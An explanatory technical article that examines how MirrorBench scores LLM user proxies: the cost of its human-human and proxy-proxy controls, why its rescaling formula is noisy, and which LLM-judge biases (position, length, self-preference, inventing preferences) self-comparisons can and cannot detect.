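A developer describes a MirrorBench run in a configuration file that lists the proxies, datasets, judges and scores. In Hathidara and colleagues' published example, the entries for the similarity score and the pairwise win rate each include `compute_controls: true`, which makes MirrorBench run the HH and PP controls for that score. Another setting, `num_judge_samples`, sets the number of attempts, which is 1 for similarity and 3 for the pairwise comparison.

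The controls need many more judgements. If they use as many attempts as the scores themselves, one proxy on all 795 conversations requires:

| | Similarity | Pairwise | Rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy's scores | 795 | 2,385 | 1,590 | 4,770 |
| Human-human control | 795 | 2,385 | | 3,180 |
| Proxy-proxy control | 795 | 2,385 | | 3,180 |
| Human reference alone | | | 1,590 | 1,590 |

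The total rises from 4,770 judgements to 12,720, which matters for the budget because the judge already accounts for most of the tokens in a MirrorBench run. A developer who tests several proxies can reuse the human-human control and the verdicts on the human references, since these depend only on the judge, the prompt and the real conversations. Each further proxy then needs 7,950 judgements, including 3,180 for its own proxy-proxy control.

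### What temperature 0 and caching do to repeated judgements

Repeating a judgement adds little new information. Hathidara and colleagues run every model at temperature 0, which removes nearly all variation between runs. The second attempt at a rubric verdict uses the same prompt as the first, so the two will almost always agree, and a conversation will hardly ever score 0.5 rather than 0 or 1.

In the pairwise comparison, only the order of the two conversations changes between attempts, so three attempts can produce at most two different prompts. In the bicycle example, the third attempt repeated the first, which gave the person's side extra weight without adding evidence. On average, all three random draws put the proxy in the same position in a quarter of conversations. These imbalances tend to cancel out over a whole dataset, but showing each pair once in each order would balance every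 conversation and take two judgements instead of three.

In the pairwise controls, the two conversations are identical, so swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged and the judge receives the same prompt three times. MirrorBench changes only which copy it counts as the proxy.

MirrorBench also caches the judge's answers. It stores each one under a key made from the judge's name, the messages, the temperature and the score's settings, and reuses it when the same key comes up again. Unless those settings include something that distinguishes one attempt from the next, the second rubric verdict is a copy of the first, and their agreement is no evidence that the judge is consistent. Because reused answers require no new calls, the table of judgements gives an upper limit on the calls a developer pays for.

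Temperature 0 also helps explain why MirrorBench's results barely changed when Hathidara and colleagues repeated the runs with five random seeds. This stability shows that another team could reproduce the numbers with the same models and settings. It is weaker evidence that the judge's scores are robust, which a developer could test by turning the cache off and raising the temperature, or by rewording the prompt.

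A long-lived cache can also cause a score and its baseline to come from different versions of a judge. Stored answers last 30 days by default according to the paper, but 24 hours according to the guide that Hathidara and colleagues provide with the code. If a company updates a judge without changing its name, a developer who then tests a new proxy would get scores from the updated judge but could get human-human controls from the old one. The example configuration reduces this risk by naming a dated release of Claude-4-Sonnet, and the command `mirrorbench cache purge` clears the stored answers.

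MirrorBench keeps the judge's written reasons along with its scores, and the reasons are worth reading for the controls. If the judge gives a similarity of 1 because the two conversations are identical, the score is not evidence that the judge found the user human.

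## What does rescaling between the two controls do to a score?

Rescaling turns a raw score into a position between two reference points, or anchors. For the pairwise win rate, MirrorBench uses the proxy-proxy control (PP) as the lower anchor and the human-human control (HH) as the upper one:

rescaled score = clip((raw − PP) / max(0.000001, HH − PP), 0, 1)

Here raw is the proxy's average win rate against real people, and HH and PP are the averages of the two controls. The "max" replaces any divisor below one millionth with one millionth, which avoids division by zero. The "clip" sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

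Hathidara and colleagues interpret 0 as "no better than its own PP baseline" and 1 as indistinguishable from a human under the same judge. For the pairwise win rate, both controls have the same expected value, so there is no distance between them on which to place a score. The scale would be useful if the controls were far apart.

### Why both controls average 0.5

Suppose that in a self-comparison the judge picks copy A with probability a and copy B with probability b, and declares a tie with probability t, so a + b + t = 1. MirrorBench randomly chooses which copy counts as the proxy's. The copies are identical, so this choice can't affect the judge's verdict.

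If copy A counts as the proxy's, the expected score is a + t/2. If copy B does, it is b + t/2. Each happens half the time, so the expected score overall is:

½(a + t/2) + ½(b + t/2) = ½(a + b + t) = ½

Rescaling cancels out the judge's biases, whether towards the first text, long messages or its own writing. Hathidara and colleagues note that a pairwise self-comparison should ideally give about 0.5.

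The same argument applies to a person's conversation and to a proxy's, so the expected value of HH − PP is exactly zero. Caching doesn't change this, because a stored verdict also doesn't depend on which copy counts as the proxy's.

The derivation would fail if the software didn't follow the procedure described. If it always counted copy A as the proxy's, the control would measure how much the judge favours the first position. If it scored unreadable answers as 0, the controls could fall below 0.5, and a gap between them could mean that the judge gave more unreadable answers on one set of conversations. HH − PP would not measure how human the proxy sounds in either case.

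### The formula on published win rates

Take the ChatbotArena win rates of the GPT-4o proxy (0.499) and the Claude-4-Sonnet proxy (0.652). If both controls equal 0.5, the formula gives:

- GPT-4o: (0.499 − 0.5) / 0.000001 = −1,000, which becomes 0
- Claude-4-Sonnet: (0.652 − 0.5) / 0.000001 = 152,000, which becomes 1

A proxy with a raw win rate of 0.501 would also get 1.

The judge picked the GPT-4o proxy almost exactly as often as the real person, which Hathidara and colleagues call "indistinguishable" when they discuss the raw win rate, yet the proxy's rescaled score is the lowest possible. The Claude-4-Sonnet proxy won nearly two thirds of the time, so the judge could tell it from a person more often, but it gets the score that is supposed to mean the judge could not tell them apart. With equal controls, the formula only tests whether the raw win rate is above 0.5, which is already clear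 from the raw win rate.

Rescaling can also exaggerate disagreements between judges. In the judge-swap experiment by Hathidara and colleagues, with both controls at 0.5, the rescaled score would be 1 for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which favoured the proxy, and 0 for any judge that favoured the person even slightly. The formula can't correct for differences between judges, because each control has the same expected value for every judge. The researchers recommend using several judges and applying the controls where feasible, so that readers don't make too much of one judge's biases.

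### Noise in the divisor

In a real run, each control is an average over a limited number of judgements, so it will usually miss 0.5 by a little. Suppose the judge never declares a tie, and MirrorBench makes three random choices of which copy to count for each of 200 conversations. Each control is then the average of 600 coin flips. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is 0.5/√600, or about 0.020. The standard error of the difference between the two controls is √2 times as large, or about 0.029.

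Chance alone can therefore easily make HH − PP equal to 0.03 or −0.03. The table applies the formula to three raw win rates with controls that are all plausible under these assumptions:

| HH | PP | Raw 0.499 (GPT-4o) | Raw 0.501 | Raw 0.652 (Claude-4-Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.485 | 0.515 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
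| 0.480 | 0.490 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4o's rescaled score ranges from 0 to 1 although neither the proxy nor the judge has changed.

A proxy that matches people perfectly and has a raw win rate of exactly 0.5 gets a rescaled score of 0 about half the time, when PP is above 0.5. It gets 1 about a quarter of the time, when both controls are below 0.5. In the remaining quarter, PP is below 0.5 and HH is above it, and the score is between 0 and 1. Adding more conversations doesn't improve these odds, because they depend only on which side of 0.5 each control falls.

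Chance can also reverse a ranking, because each proxy has its own PP. Suppose HH is 0.50. Proxy X has a raw win rate of 0.49 and a PP of 0.48, so its rescaled score is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. Proxy Y has a higher raw win rate, 0.51, but a PP of 0.52, so its rescaled score is 0.

The formula turns win rates far from 0.5 into 0 or 1, so this noise doesn't affect them. For example, a win rate of 0.652 becomes 1 because it is well above any control that chance is likely to produce, and a win rate of 0.40 becomes 0. Only win rates close to 0.5 get intermediate scores, and those scores mostly reflect the random choice of which copy to count.

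Ties reduce the noise but don't improve the formula, because they only move both controls closer to 0.5, as in the first row of the table.

### One run with its controls

In the January version of the paper, Hathidara and colleagues printed the software's report for one run. It covers a GPT-4o proxy on 200 ChatbotArena conversations, with Claude-4-Sonnet as the judge:

| | Similarity score | Pairwise win rate |
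|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.549 | 0.442 |
| HH | 0.990 | 0.499 |
| PP | 0.990 | 0.501 |
| HH − PP | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Rescaled | not given | 0.445 |

The pairwise controls match the derivation. They are closer to 0.5 than coin flips would usually be, probably because the judge called nearly all the identical pairs a tie. When it compared the proxy with the person, it called only 6 of 600 comparisons a tie.

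The formula gives a rescaled score of 0 because the raw win rate is below PP, but the report shows 0.445. The software may rescale each conversation separately and then average the results, although the paper describes averaging first. With a divisor of one millionth, a conversation would count as 1 if the proxy won more than half its points and as 0 otherwise. The average would then be the share of conversations that the proxy won, and 0.445 is exactly 89 out of 200.

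If this explanation is right, the software counts majority votes rather than placing the proxy between two anchors. The count is close to the raw win rate here, but it treats a 2–1 win the same as a 3–0 win. If the three verdicts had always agreed, the standard deviation of the conversations' scores would have been about 0.50. It was 0.404 in this run, which implies that the verdicts disagreed in more than a third of the conversations.

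The report gives both controls for similarity but no rescaled score. The formula would be useless here too, because both controls are 0.99. Any proxy with a raw score below 0.99 would get 0, however closely it resembled the person.

The paper's comparison of the six proxies doesn't depend on the rescaling. Hathidara and colleagues write that their judge scores are calibrated, but for the pairwise comparison their main figure plots the raw win rate minus 0.5, with the two controls as separate lines. The raw scores are also uncertain. For the same combination of models and dataset, the later version of the paper gives a win rate of 0.499, which is 0.057 higher than in the January report. The 95% margin of error in the January report is 0.056.

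### What two anchors need

Apart from clipping and the minimum divisor, the arithmetic of rescaling is simple:

r = (s − L) / (U − L)

Here s is the raw score, L is the lower anchor, U is the upper anchor, and r is the rescaled score. Rescaling works only if the texts behind L and U differ in the quality the judge is rating. An evaluator can check this before testing any proxy by having the judge score both sets of texts and seeing whether the average scores clearly differ.

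The anchors also have to be precise relative to the distance between them. If the errors in the three scores are independent and small compared with that distance, the standard error of the rescaled score is roughly:

√(e_s² + (1 − r)² e_L² + r² e_U²) / (U − L)

where e_s, e_L and e_U are the standard errors of the raw score and the two anchors. Suppose each is 0.03 and the proxy is halfway between the anchors. If the anchors are 0.40 apart, the rescaled score has a standard error of about 0.09. If they are only 0.10 apart, it is about 0.37, and a rescaled score of 0.5 says very little. More conversations reduce the errors, so a small but real distance can still be usable with enough data. MirrorBench's pairwise anchors have no real distance between them, so extra data can't help.

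The raw score's confidence interval is also too narrow for the rescaled score. In the January report, the margin of error of 0.056 applies to the raw win rate, and the rescaled score has no interval. An evaluator can get one by repeatedly resampling the conversations with replacement, recalculating the score and both anchors each time, and measuring how much the rescaled score varies. This also accounts for correlated errors in the three numbers, which arise because all three are calculated from the same conversations.

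Clipping also hides how far a score lies beyond an anchor. Win rates of 0.51 and 0.652 both become 1, although the first is close to parity and the second means the judge clearly prefers the proxy to real people. Without clipping, a score above 1 would show that preference.

Hathidara and colleagues treat higher pairwise scores as better when they compare proxies, even though they define a proxy with a win rate near 0.5 as indistinguishable from people. If the aim is to resemble people, the distance from 0.5 is a better measure. That distance is 0.001 for the GPT-4o proxy and 0.152 for the Claude-4-Sonnet proxy, which reverses their order. A distance of zero doesn't prove that a proxy writes like people, because a judge that picks at random would also produce it.

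### A proxy without a goal as the lower anchor

A better lower anchor would come from text that the judge identifies as artificial. Hathidara and colleagues produced such text when they tested proxies with no description of the user or the user's goal. These proxies wrote generic, repetitive messages. On ChatbotArena, their win rates were 0.296 for GPT-4o and 0.022 for Claude-4-Sonnet.

The upper anchor can be parity with people, a win rate of 0.5. Parity follows from the definition of the win rate, so it has no sampling error, and there is no need to run a human-human control to estimate it. A rescaled score of 1 then means that the judge picks the proxy as often as the person. The results depend on which model supplies the lower anchor:

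| Raw win rate | Lower anchor 0.296 (GPT-4o without a goal) | Lower anchor 0.022 (Claude-4-Sonnet without a goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.350 (invented example) | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 0.499 (GPT-4o) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.652 (Claude-4-Sonnet) | 1.75 | 1.32 |

GPT-4o's score is now 1.00 instead of 0, which fits its near-even record against people. The choice of lower anchor hardly affects this score because GPT-4o's raw score is so close to the upper anchor. The weaker proxy in the first row can seem far from human or fairly close, depending on the lower anchor.

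All the proxies in a comparison need the same lower anchor. If each used its own version without a goal, a model that writes poorly without instructions could get a higher rescaled score for the same raw win rate, because its anchor would be lower. An evaluator could avoid this by saving one set of conversations from a proxy without a goal, having every judge score that set, and publishing it with the results.

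A rescaled score is also less precise when the anchors are closer together. If the scores of individual conversations vary as much as in the January report, the standard error of GPT-4o's raw win rate over ChatbotArena's 195 conversations is about 0.029. Its rescaled score then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.28 with the lower anchor at 0.296, and about 0.12 with the lower anchor at 0.022.

On ClariQ, both proxies without a goal had a win rate of 0.000. With anchors at 0 and 0.5, rescaling doubles the raw win rate without adding information, so GPT-4o's 0.419 becomes 0.84 and Claude-4-Sonnet's 0.620 becomes 1.24. A win rate already has two natural marks, 0 for a proxy that always loses and 0.5 for parity, and as Sood points out, it directly measures how often one system would beat another. The raw win rate, its confidence interval and a reminder that 0.5 is parity would probably serve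 most readers better.

Changing the lower anchor cannot correct a judge's preference for proxies over people. GPT-5 favoured the GPT-4o proxy in the judge-swap experiment, so under that judge the proxy's rescaled score would be above 1 whatever the lower anchor.

Rescaling is more useful for the rubric verdict, because a pass rate alone doesn't show how well people would do. Real people's conversations can be scored one at a time to set the upper anchor, and conversations from a proxy without a goal to set the lower one. If people pass 80% of the time, the proxy without a goal 10% and the proxy under test 66%, the tested proxy has covered 56 of the 70 percentage points between the anchors, so its rescaled score is 80%. A stricter judge might give pass rates of 50%, 5% and 41%, which also rescale to 80%.

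For the similarity score, the same experiment provides a lower anchor but not a good upper one. The GPT-4o proxy scored 0.554 with a full description and 0.156 without a goal. If 0.156 is the lower anchor and the January report's human-human control of 0.99 is the upper one, the proxy with a full description covers 0.398 of the 0.834 between them, or 48%. But 0.99 is the score for an exact copy. Another person with the same question would word it differently and probably score lower, so 48% likely understates how close the proxy comes to people.

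### Human-normalised game scores

Researchers who train AI systems to play video games have used the same arithmetic for years. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a program called DQN on 49 Atari games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. A score of 400 means very different things in different games, so they converted each score to a percentage:

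human-normalised score = 100 × (program − random play) / (human − random play)

Random play gets 0%, and a professional games tester with about two hours of practice on each game gets 100%. These anchors are better than MirrorBench's pairwise controls in one important way, because they come from different players and in most games the tester scores far more than random play.

Video Pinball was an exception. Random play scored 16,257 points and the tester scored 17,298, only 1,041 more. DQN scored 42,684, which rescales to 2,539%. If the tester had scored another 1,000 points, about 6% more, DQN's percentage would have fallen to about 1,295%. DQN did play much better than the tester, but its percentage is so large mostly because the tester beat random play by so little.

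The choice of person for the upper anchor matters even when the anchors are far apart. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the human tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score was 1,327%. In 2019, Marin Toromanoff and colleagues argued in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that such testers were a weak standard and proposed using human world records instead. With the Breakout record of 864 as the upper anchor, DQN scores about 46%. Both percentages are correct, but the first compares DQN with someone who had just learned the game and the second with the best players in the world. The same choice affects evaluations of user proxies, where customers typing on their phones and paid volunteers at a desk could give quite different upper anchors.

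Averaging across games caused another problem, since a few enormous percentages could hide games in which a program had learned almost nothing. In 2020, Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind presented a later program, Agent57, and also reported an average that capped each game at 100%. The cap makes sense there because a higher score is always better in a game, and extra points in Video Pinball shouldn't make up for a failure elsewhere. But in a test of human-likeness, a score far above the human level is a departure from how people behave, and a cap would hide it.

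## Which judge faults do self-comparisons reveal, and which do they miss?

Comparing a text with itself gives a poor reference point for scoring a proxy, but it can serve as a null test of the judge, because the correct answer is always "no difference". If the judge prefers one of the two identical texts, that preference must come from the judge rather than the texts.

Hathidara and colleagues count self-preference among the biases that the human-human control (HH) and the proxy-proxy control (PP) should expose, but they acknowledge that the controls don't eliminate every source of bias.

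A judge can pass an identical-answer check and still prefer a longer answer that adds no information. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judges identical answers to compare, and all the judges passed. The researchers also took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and put the reworded items before the originals. This made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer answers 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred them 8.7% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but newer judges also pass when the texts are identical and fail when they differ.

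### Dark current

A light sensor produces a small current even in total darkness. Engineers call it dark current and measure it before they trust the sensor's readings. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, use the term for a judge that picks a winner when there is nothing to choose between:

dark current = comparisons in which the judge picks a winner / all comparisons

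The comparisons are between two identical answers or two blank ones, and the judge is free to call a tie.

In one study, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.6, two open-weight models from Alibaba, judged answers to 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public dataset that marks some answers as better than others. For each question, the judge compared the better answer with an exact copy and, in both orders, with a worse answer, under each of two prompts. The neutral prompt asked for the better response and allowed a tie if the two were about equally good. The strict prompt allowed a winner only if one response had a material advantage.

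Neither judge picked a winner between identical answers under either prompt. A clean run of 102 doesn't prove that the rate is zero, so Usami and colleagues calculated the highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^102 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.029

Each judge's rate of invented preferences is therefore probably below 2.9% for questions like these.

In the comparisons with worse answers, both judges missed the study's threshold for usefulness under the strict prompt but met it under the neutral prompt. The threshold depends on how often a judge picks the better answer. The comparisons of identical answers did not reveal this difference, because a tie is always correct there, so a prompt that encourages ties cannot make a judge less accurate.

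Usami and colleagues then tested one locally run model on 485 items. It met the thresholds overall, but on questions about following precise instructions it agreed with the dataset's labels only 37.7% of the time under the strict prompt. A judge can therefore pass on average and be of little use for one kind of question. The low figure doesn't mean that the judge usually preferred the worse answer, because ties presumably count as misses.

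The identical-answer check is still worth running because some judges fail it. When Usami and colleagues gave the 102 items to other models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss exceeded the limit for invented preferences under the neutral prompt.

### Equal texts are harder than identical ones

A controlled study in the same paper shows how much an identical-answer check can miss. Usami and colleagues wrote ten tasks, each with five elements that a good answer should contain. They then made 60 pairs of answers that contained the same elements in different words and differed in length by at most five words. Three judges compared each pair in both orders and could call a tie.

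Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, returned a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical non-blank answers, but never for the 60 pairs of equal but different answers. In 58 of those pairs, it chose the same position in both orders, so swapping the answers changed the winner.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40 comparisons of identical answers** | | | |
| Judge picked a winner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
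| **60 pairs of equal but different answers** | | | |
| Same position won in both orders | 58 | 32 | 5 |
| Same answer won in both orders | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| One winner and one tie | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Two ties | 0 | 0 | 34 |

All three judges have a perfect record on identical answers but behave very differently when the wording changes. This is probably because a judge can recognise a copy without assessing its quality. When two answers differ, the judge has to decide whether the differences matter. A judge that can't do this and seldom calls ties will pick a winner on some other basis, which for Llama was position.

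The paper's original version gives Llama's dark current as 0.667, despite its perfect record, because the figure also includes 80 comparisons of blank answers. Llama picked a winner in all 80. These comparisons used only two prompts, each sent 40 times, so they are weak evidence about how often the fault occurs.

A judge like Llama could badly mislead a developer who uses MirrorBench. Its pairwise controls would come out at 0.5, as they should, but its win rate for almost any proxy would also be 0.5 if the conversations were shown in random order. The developer would take that 0.5 to mean the proxy is indistinguishable from people, when the judge had barely compared them.

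Usami and colleagues define equal quality by their checklist, and no human raters confirmed that the 60 pairs were equally good. Qwen2.5-14B picked the same answer in both orders for 27 pairs, which may reflect a real difference in clarity. That explanation doesn't work for Llama's 58 pairs, since swapping the order doesn't change which answer is clearer.

Computer programs offer a firmer test, because a researcher can verify that two different programs do the same job. In a later study by the same team, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss judged 32 such pairs and called every one a tie, in both orders. Some judges can therefore recognise when different texts are equal, at least when the texts are short, constructed pieces of code. A developer can't verify in a similar way that two simulated users sound equally human, and would need people to rate them first.

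### Swapping the order

To test for position bias, a developer can show the judge the same two texts in both orders. *BayesJudge* (2026) explains why one order isn't enough. In its model, θ is the judge's preference for text X over text Y, and β is its preference for the first position. Ignoring ties, the log-odds that X wins are:

X shown first: 2(θ + β)

X shown second: 2(θ − β)

With only one order, a strong preference for X can produce the same result as a strong preference for the first position. With both orders, adding the two equations cancels the position bias β, and subtracting them cancels the preference θ. Suppose X wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, so θ is 0.45 and β is 0.65. Without the position bias, X would win about 71% of the time.

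For two identical texts, θ is zero, so a self-comparison could in principle measure β from one order. But in MirrorBench, a judge that calls every copy a tie gives no information about β, and such a judge can still choose by position when the texts differ, as Llama does. If the judge does pick winners, MirrorBench's average doesn't show which position won.

Banning ties would force the judge to pick a position, but *BayesJudge* shows that forced choices can't separate real preferences from ties the judge had to break. A judge that finds every pair equal and a judge with strong but evenly divided preferences could both produce a 50–50 split.

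Zheng and colleagues ran a swap test on pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases, but in only 11.2% after the assistants were renamed in the prompt, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A".

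Position bias is now small in some judges and large in others. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and measured how far the win share of the answer shown first was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.008 for Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in MirrorBench's main comparison. That is a good sign for MirrorBench, although the judge's position bias may be different for user messages than for chatbot answers.

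Position biases in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving a small average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini had no significant position bias overall, but it had a significant one on 24 of the 29 questions when each was analysed separately. The share of verdicts that change when the order of the answers is swapped is more informative. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured this share on 1,120 pairs of answers and reported 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

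Repeating a judgement in the same order doesn't test for position bias, because a judge that always picked the first text would be perfectly consistent. Two of the judges in the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for consistency across repeated runs but had position biases above 0.10.

Random order keeps position bias from favouring the proxy or the person, but it doesn't restore the lost information. If a judge chooses by position in a fraction f of conversations and would otherwise pick the proxy with probability w, the expected win rate is:

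(1 − f) × w + f / 2

If w is 0.20 and f is 0.5, the win rate is 0.35. A poor proxy therefore looks closer to parity than it is, and a developer needs the swap test to measure f.

### Length and other surface features

The human-human (HH) and proxy-proxy (PP) baselines can't reveal a judge's preference for long texts, because they compare each text with its copy, which has the same length. For the same reason, they can't reveal a preference for politeness, formatting or any other feature of the text itself.

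The padded lists in the 2023 study test directly for length bias because they add length without adding information. Newer judges seem to do better. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 judges. However, they used one prompt and didn't hold answer quality constant, so a judge could still favour length in another task.

Other surface features still have large effects. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also had source labels and citations. Under an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time for one set of questions. Extra length alone didn't explain the preference. Source labels without the supporting text had one of the strongest effects, so the judge seems to have favored answers that looked well sourced.

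Testing a user proxy's judge for length bias takes more care because real people often write short messages, so a judge that marks down a padded message may be right. The fault is much clearer if the judge prefers a version of a real user's message padded with empty pleasantries over the original.

### Self-preference

Self-comparisons would miss a judge's preference for its own writing. A person wrote both texts in HH and the same proxy wrote both in PP, so any bonus the judge gives its own writing cancels out, even if the proxy is the judge model itself.

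A test for self-preference needs texts by different authors and a way to tell self-preference apart from ordinary mistakes. If a model gets a maths problem wrong and later, as a judge, prefers its wrong answer to a correct one, it may be favouring its own work, or it may be unable to solve the problem.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these explanations by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The judge compares each with the same better answer, and the researchers calculate:

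excess = P(judge votes for its own answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's answer)

If the judge is only confused, it should vote for both inferior answers about equally often, and the excess should be near zero.

On a set of maths problems, Llama-3.1-70B gave its own wrong answers a 28.3% chance of winning, 2.1 percentage points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Without that comparison, the 28.3% would look like self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance, 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, but this result is based on only 20 problems because Qwen got few wrong.

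Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original method. Self-preference is therefore real for some judges, but much smaller than estimates from raw votes.

The matching is imperfect because two answers can both lose to a third and still differ in quality. For open-ended tasks, it also relied on other language models to judge which answer was better. Stricter ways of matching gave similar results.

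A developer could adapt the method to MirrorBench, where Claude-4-Sonnet picks its own proxy over the real user 65% of the time on ChatbotArena. Human raters would first identify conversations in which the real user sounds more human than both the Claude proxy and, say, the Gemini proxy. If the Claude judge then picks the Claude proxy over the real user more often than it picks the Gemini proxy over the real user, the difference is evidence of self-preference. The evidence would be stronger if the developer used only conversations in which the raters found the two proxies equally unconvincing.

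### Differences that a judge should notice

A judge that calls every pair a tie passes every pairwise self-comparison. To rule out such a judge, a developer needs pairs with known differences, preferably both large and small.

Usami and colleagues made pairs like this by removing required elements from answers. When one answer had a single extra element, Qwen2.5-32B picked that answer 94% of the time. A stricter instruction about ties stopped the judge from choosing between equal answers, but it also reduced that 94% to 50%, with the judge calling a tie in the other half of the comparisons. When the better answer had five extra elements, the judge still picked it every time.

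Usami and colleagues first concluded that the stricter prompt had moved the judge's threshold without reducing its ability to tell answers apart, but later withdrew that claim. The perfect result for large differences is also weaker evidence of that ability than it seems, because the better answer was four words shorter in all ten tasks, and a judge that favored shorter answers would have done just as well.

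Zhao and colleagues found the same drawback with newer judges and differences that people had checked. They wrote 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out part of the supporting evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer every time under an ordinary prompt and 2% of the time under the strictest of five prompts.

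The prompt partly explains that collapse, since under its strictest version the judge must call a tie when answers differ only in supporting detail. But under a milder version, which allows complete support as a tiebreaker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still picked the complete answer only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and almost all the other verdicts were ties. When one answer was plainly wrong, the judges picked the right one at least 93% of the time, so a test with only obvious differences would not have revealed the problem.

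A judge may also fail to detect a difference in one format but detect it in another. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When shown 3,662 of these tied pairs side by side, all with a known better answer, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time.

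Some studies count a pair as a tie when the judge's choice changes after the order of the two items is reversed, which mixes position bias with a failure to notice differences. By this definition, the judges in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tied on about 24 to 45% of pairs of search results, and the rate rose as the results became closer in quality. The judges seldom preferred the worse result in both orders, so they mainly missed differences rather than consistently choosing the wrong result.

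In a MirrorBench experiment that works as a known-difference test, Hathidara and colleagues gave some proxies only a short topic phrase instead of a full description of the user. In one case, a real user asked a logic puzzle about whether Joe is faster than Mark, and the proxy with only a topic asked whether Usain Bolt is faster than a cheetah. The proxy's message sounds natural but has little to do with what the user wanted.

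On ClariQ, this change lowered the Claude-4-Sonnet proxy's similarity score from 0.213 to 0.189 but raised its pairwise win rate from 0.620 to 0.838. In the pairwise comparison, the judge's only task is to pick the user who sounds more human, so it isn't necessarily at fault. But a developer who looked only at the win rate would conclude that the proxy had improved.

### New wording and unreadable answers

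Human-human (HH) and proxy-proxy (PP) comparisons are also poor tests of prompt sensitivity, because the two copies being compared are identical however a developer words the instructions. To measure prompt sensitivity, a developer has to repeat real comparisons under several wordings.

Some changes to a judge's prompt affect its verdicts far more than others. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 50 pairs of financial answers. It picked the more complete answer 92% of the time with the original prompt and 93 to 95% of the time with two close paraphrases. When the prompt required a tie whenever the final answers matched, it returned only ties.

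Extra material in the prompt can also change a verdict. When Usami and colleagues added a third, faulty program to each pair of equivalent programs and told the judge to compare only the original two, Qwen3.8's tie rate under the neutral prompt fell from 100% to 86%, while gpt-oss's stayed at 100%.

A judge can also fail by returning verdicts that the software can't read. Mistral's Devstral Small 2 often wrapped its verdict in formatting that the study's software rejected. Under the neutral prompt, this happened in 22 of 102 comparisons of identical answers and 166 of 204 comparisons of different answers. Self-comparisons therefore revealed the fault but greatly understated how often it occurred when the answers differed.

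### A test for each fault

| Fault | Can HH and PP show it? | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
| Invented preference | Only between identical texts, and only if the developer counts ties and wins separately | Different texts that people rate as equally good, with ties allowed |
| Position bias | Only if the judge picks winners between copies and the developer counts them by position | The same two texts in both orders |
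| Length bias | No | The same content at two lengths |
| Self-preference | No | The judge's votes for its own text and for another model's text of similar quality |
| Prompt sensitivity | Rarely, because copies stay identical under any wording | Real comparisons under several wordings |
| Inability to see real differences | No, because a judge that always ties passes | Pairs with large and small differences that people have confirmed |
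| Unreadable answers | Partly, but the rate may be far too low | A count of unreadable answers in real comparisons |

To check for invented preferences, a developer should report how often the judge tied on the copies, since the average is about 0.5 whether or not the judge invents them.

The tests for length bias, self-preference and small differences need new texts, and most also need human ratings. But a developer can collect these texts and ratings once and reuse them whenever the judge or prompt changes.

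## What would comparing different people, or separate runs of a proxy, show?

Comparing different people who want the same thing shows how alike their conversations are, which comparing one person's conversation with an exact copy can't show. Of two customers who want to return a kettle, one may type "return kettle order 4471" while the other explains over three sentences that it was a wedding present. If a judge gives such pairs 0.60 on average, a proxy that scores 0.55 against real people is almost as close to them as they are to each other, even though 0.55 looks poor against the ceiling of about 1 that a self-comparison gives.

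The 0.60 comes from a distinct-pair baseline. To build one for people, a developer can give two people the same goal, have one person do the same task on two occasions, or search existing conversations for different people with similar goals.

### Two people with one goal

The τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues used this kind of baseline, with three people for each task. To compare two groups on a feature, such as the share of very short messages, they used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

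match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

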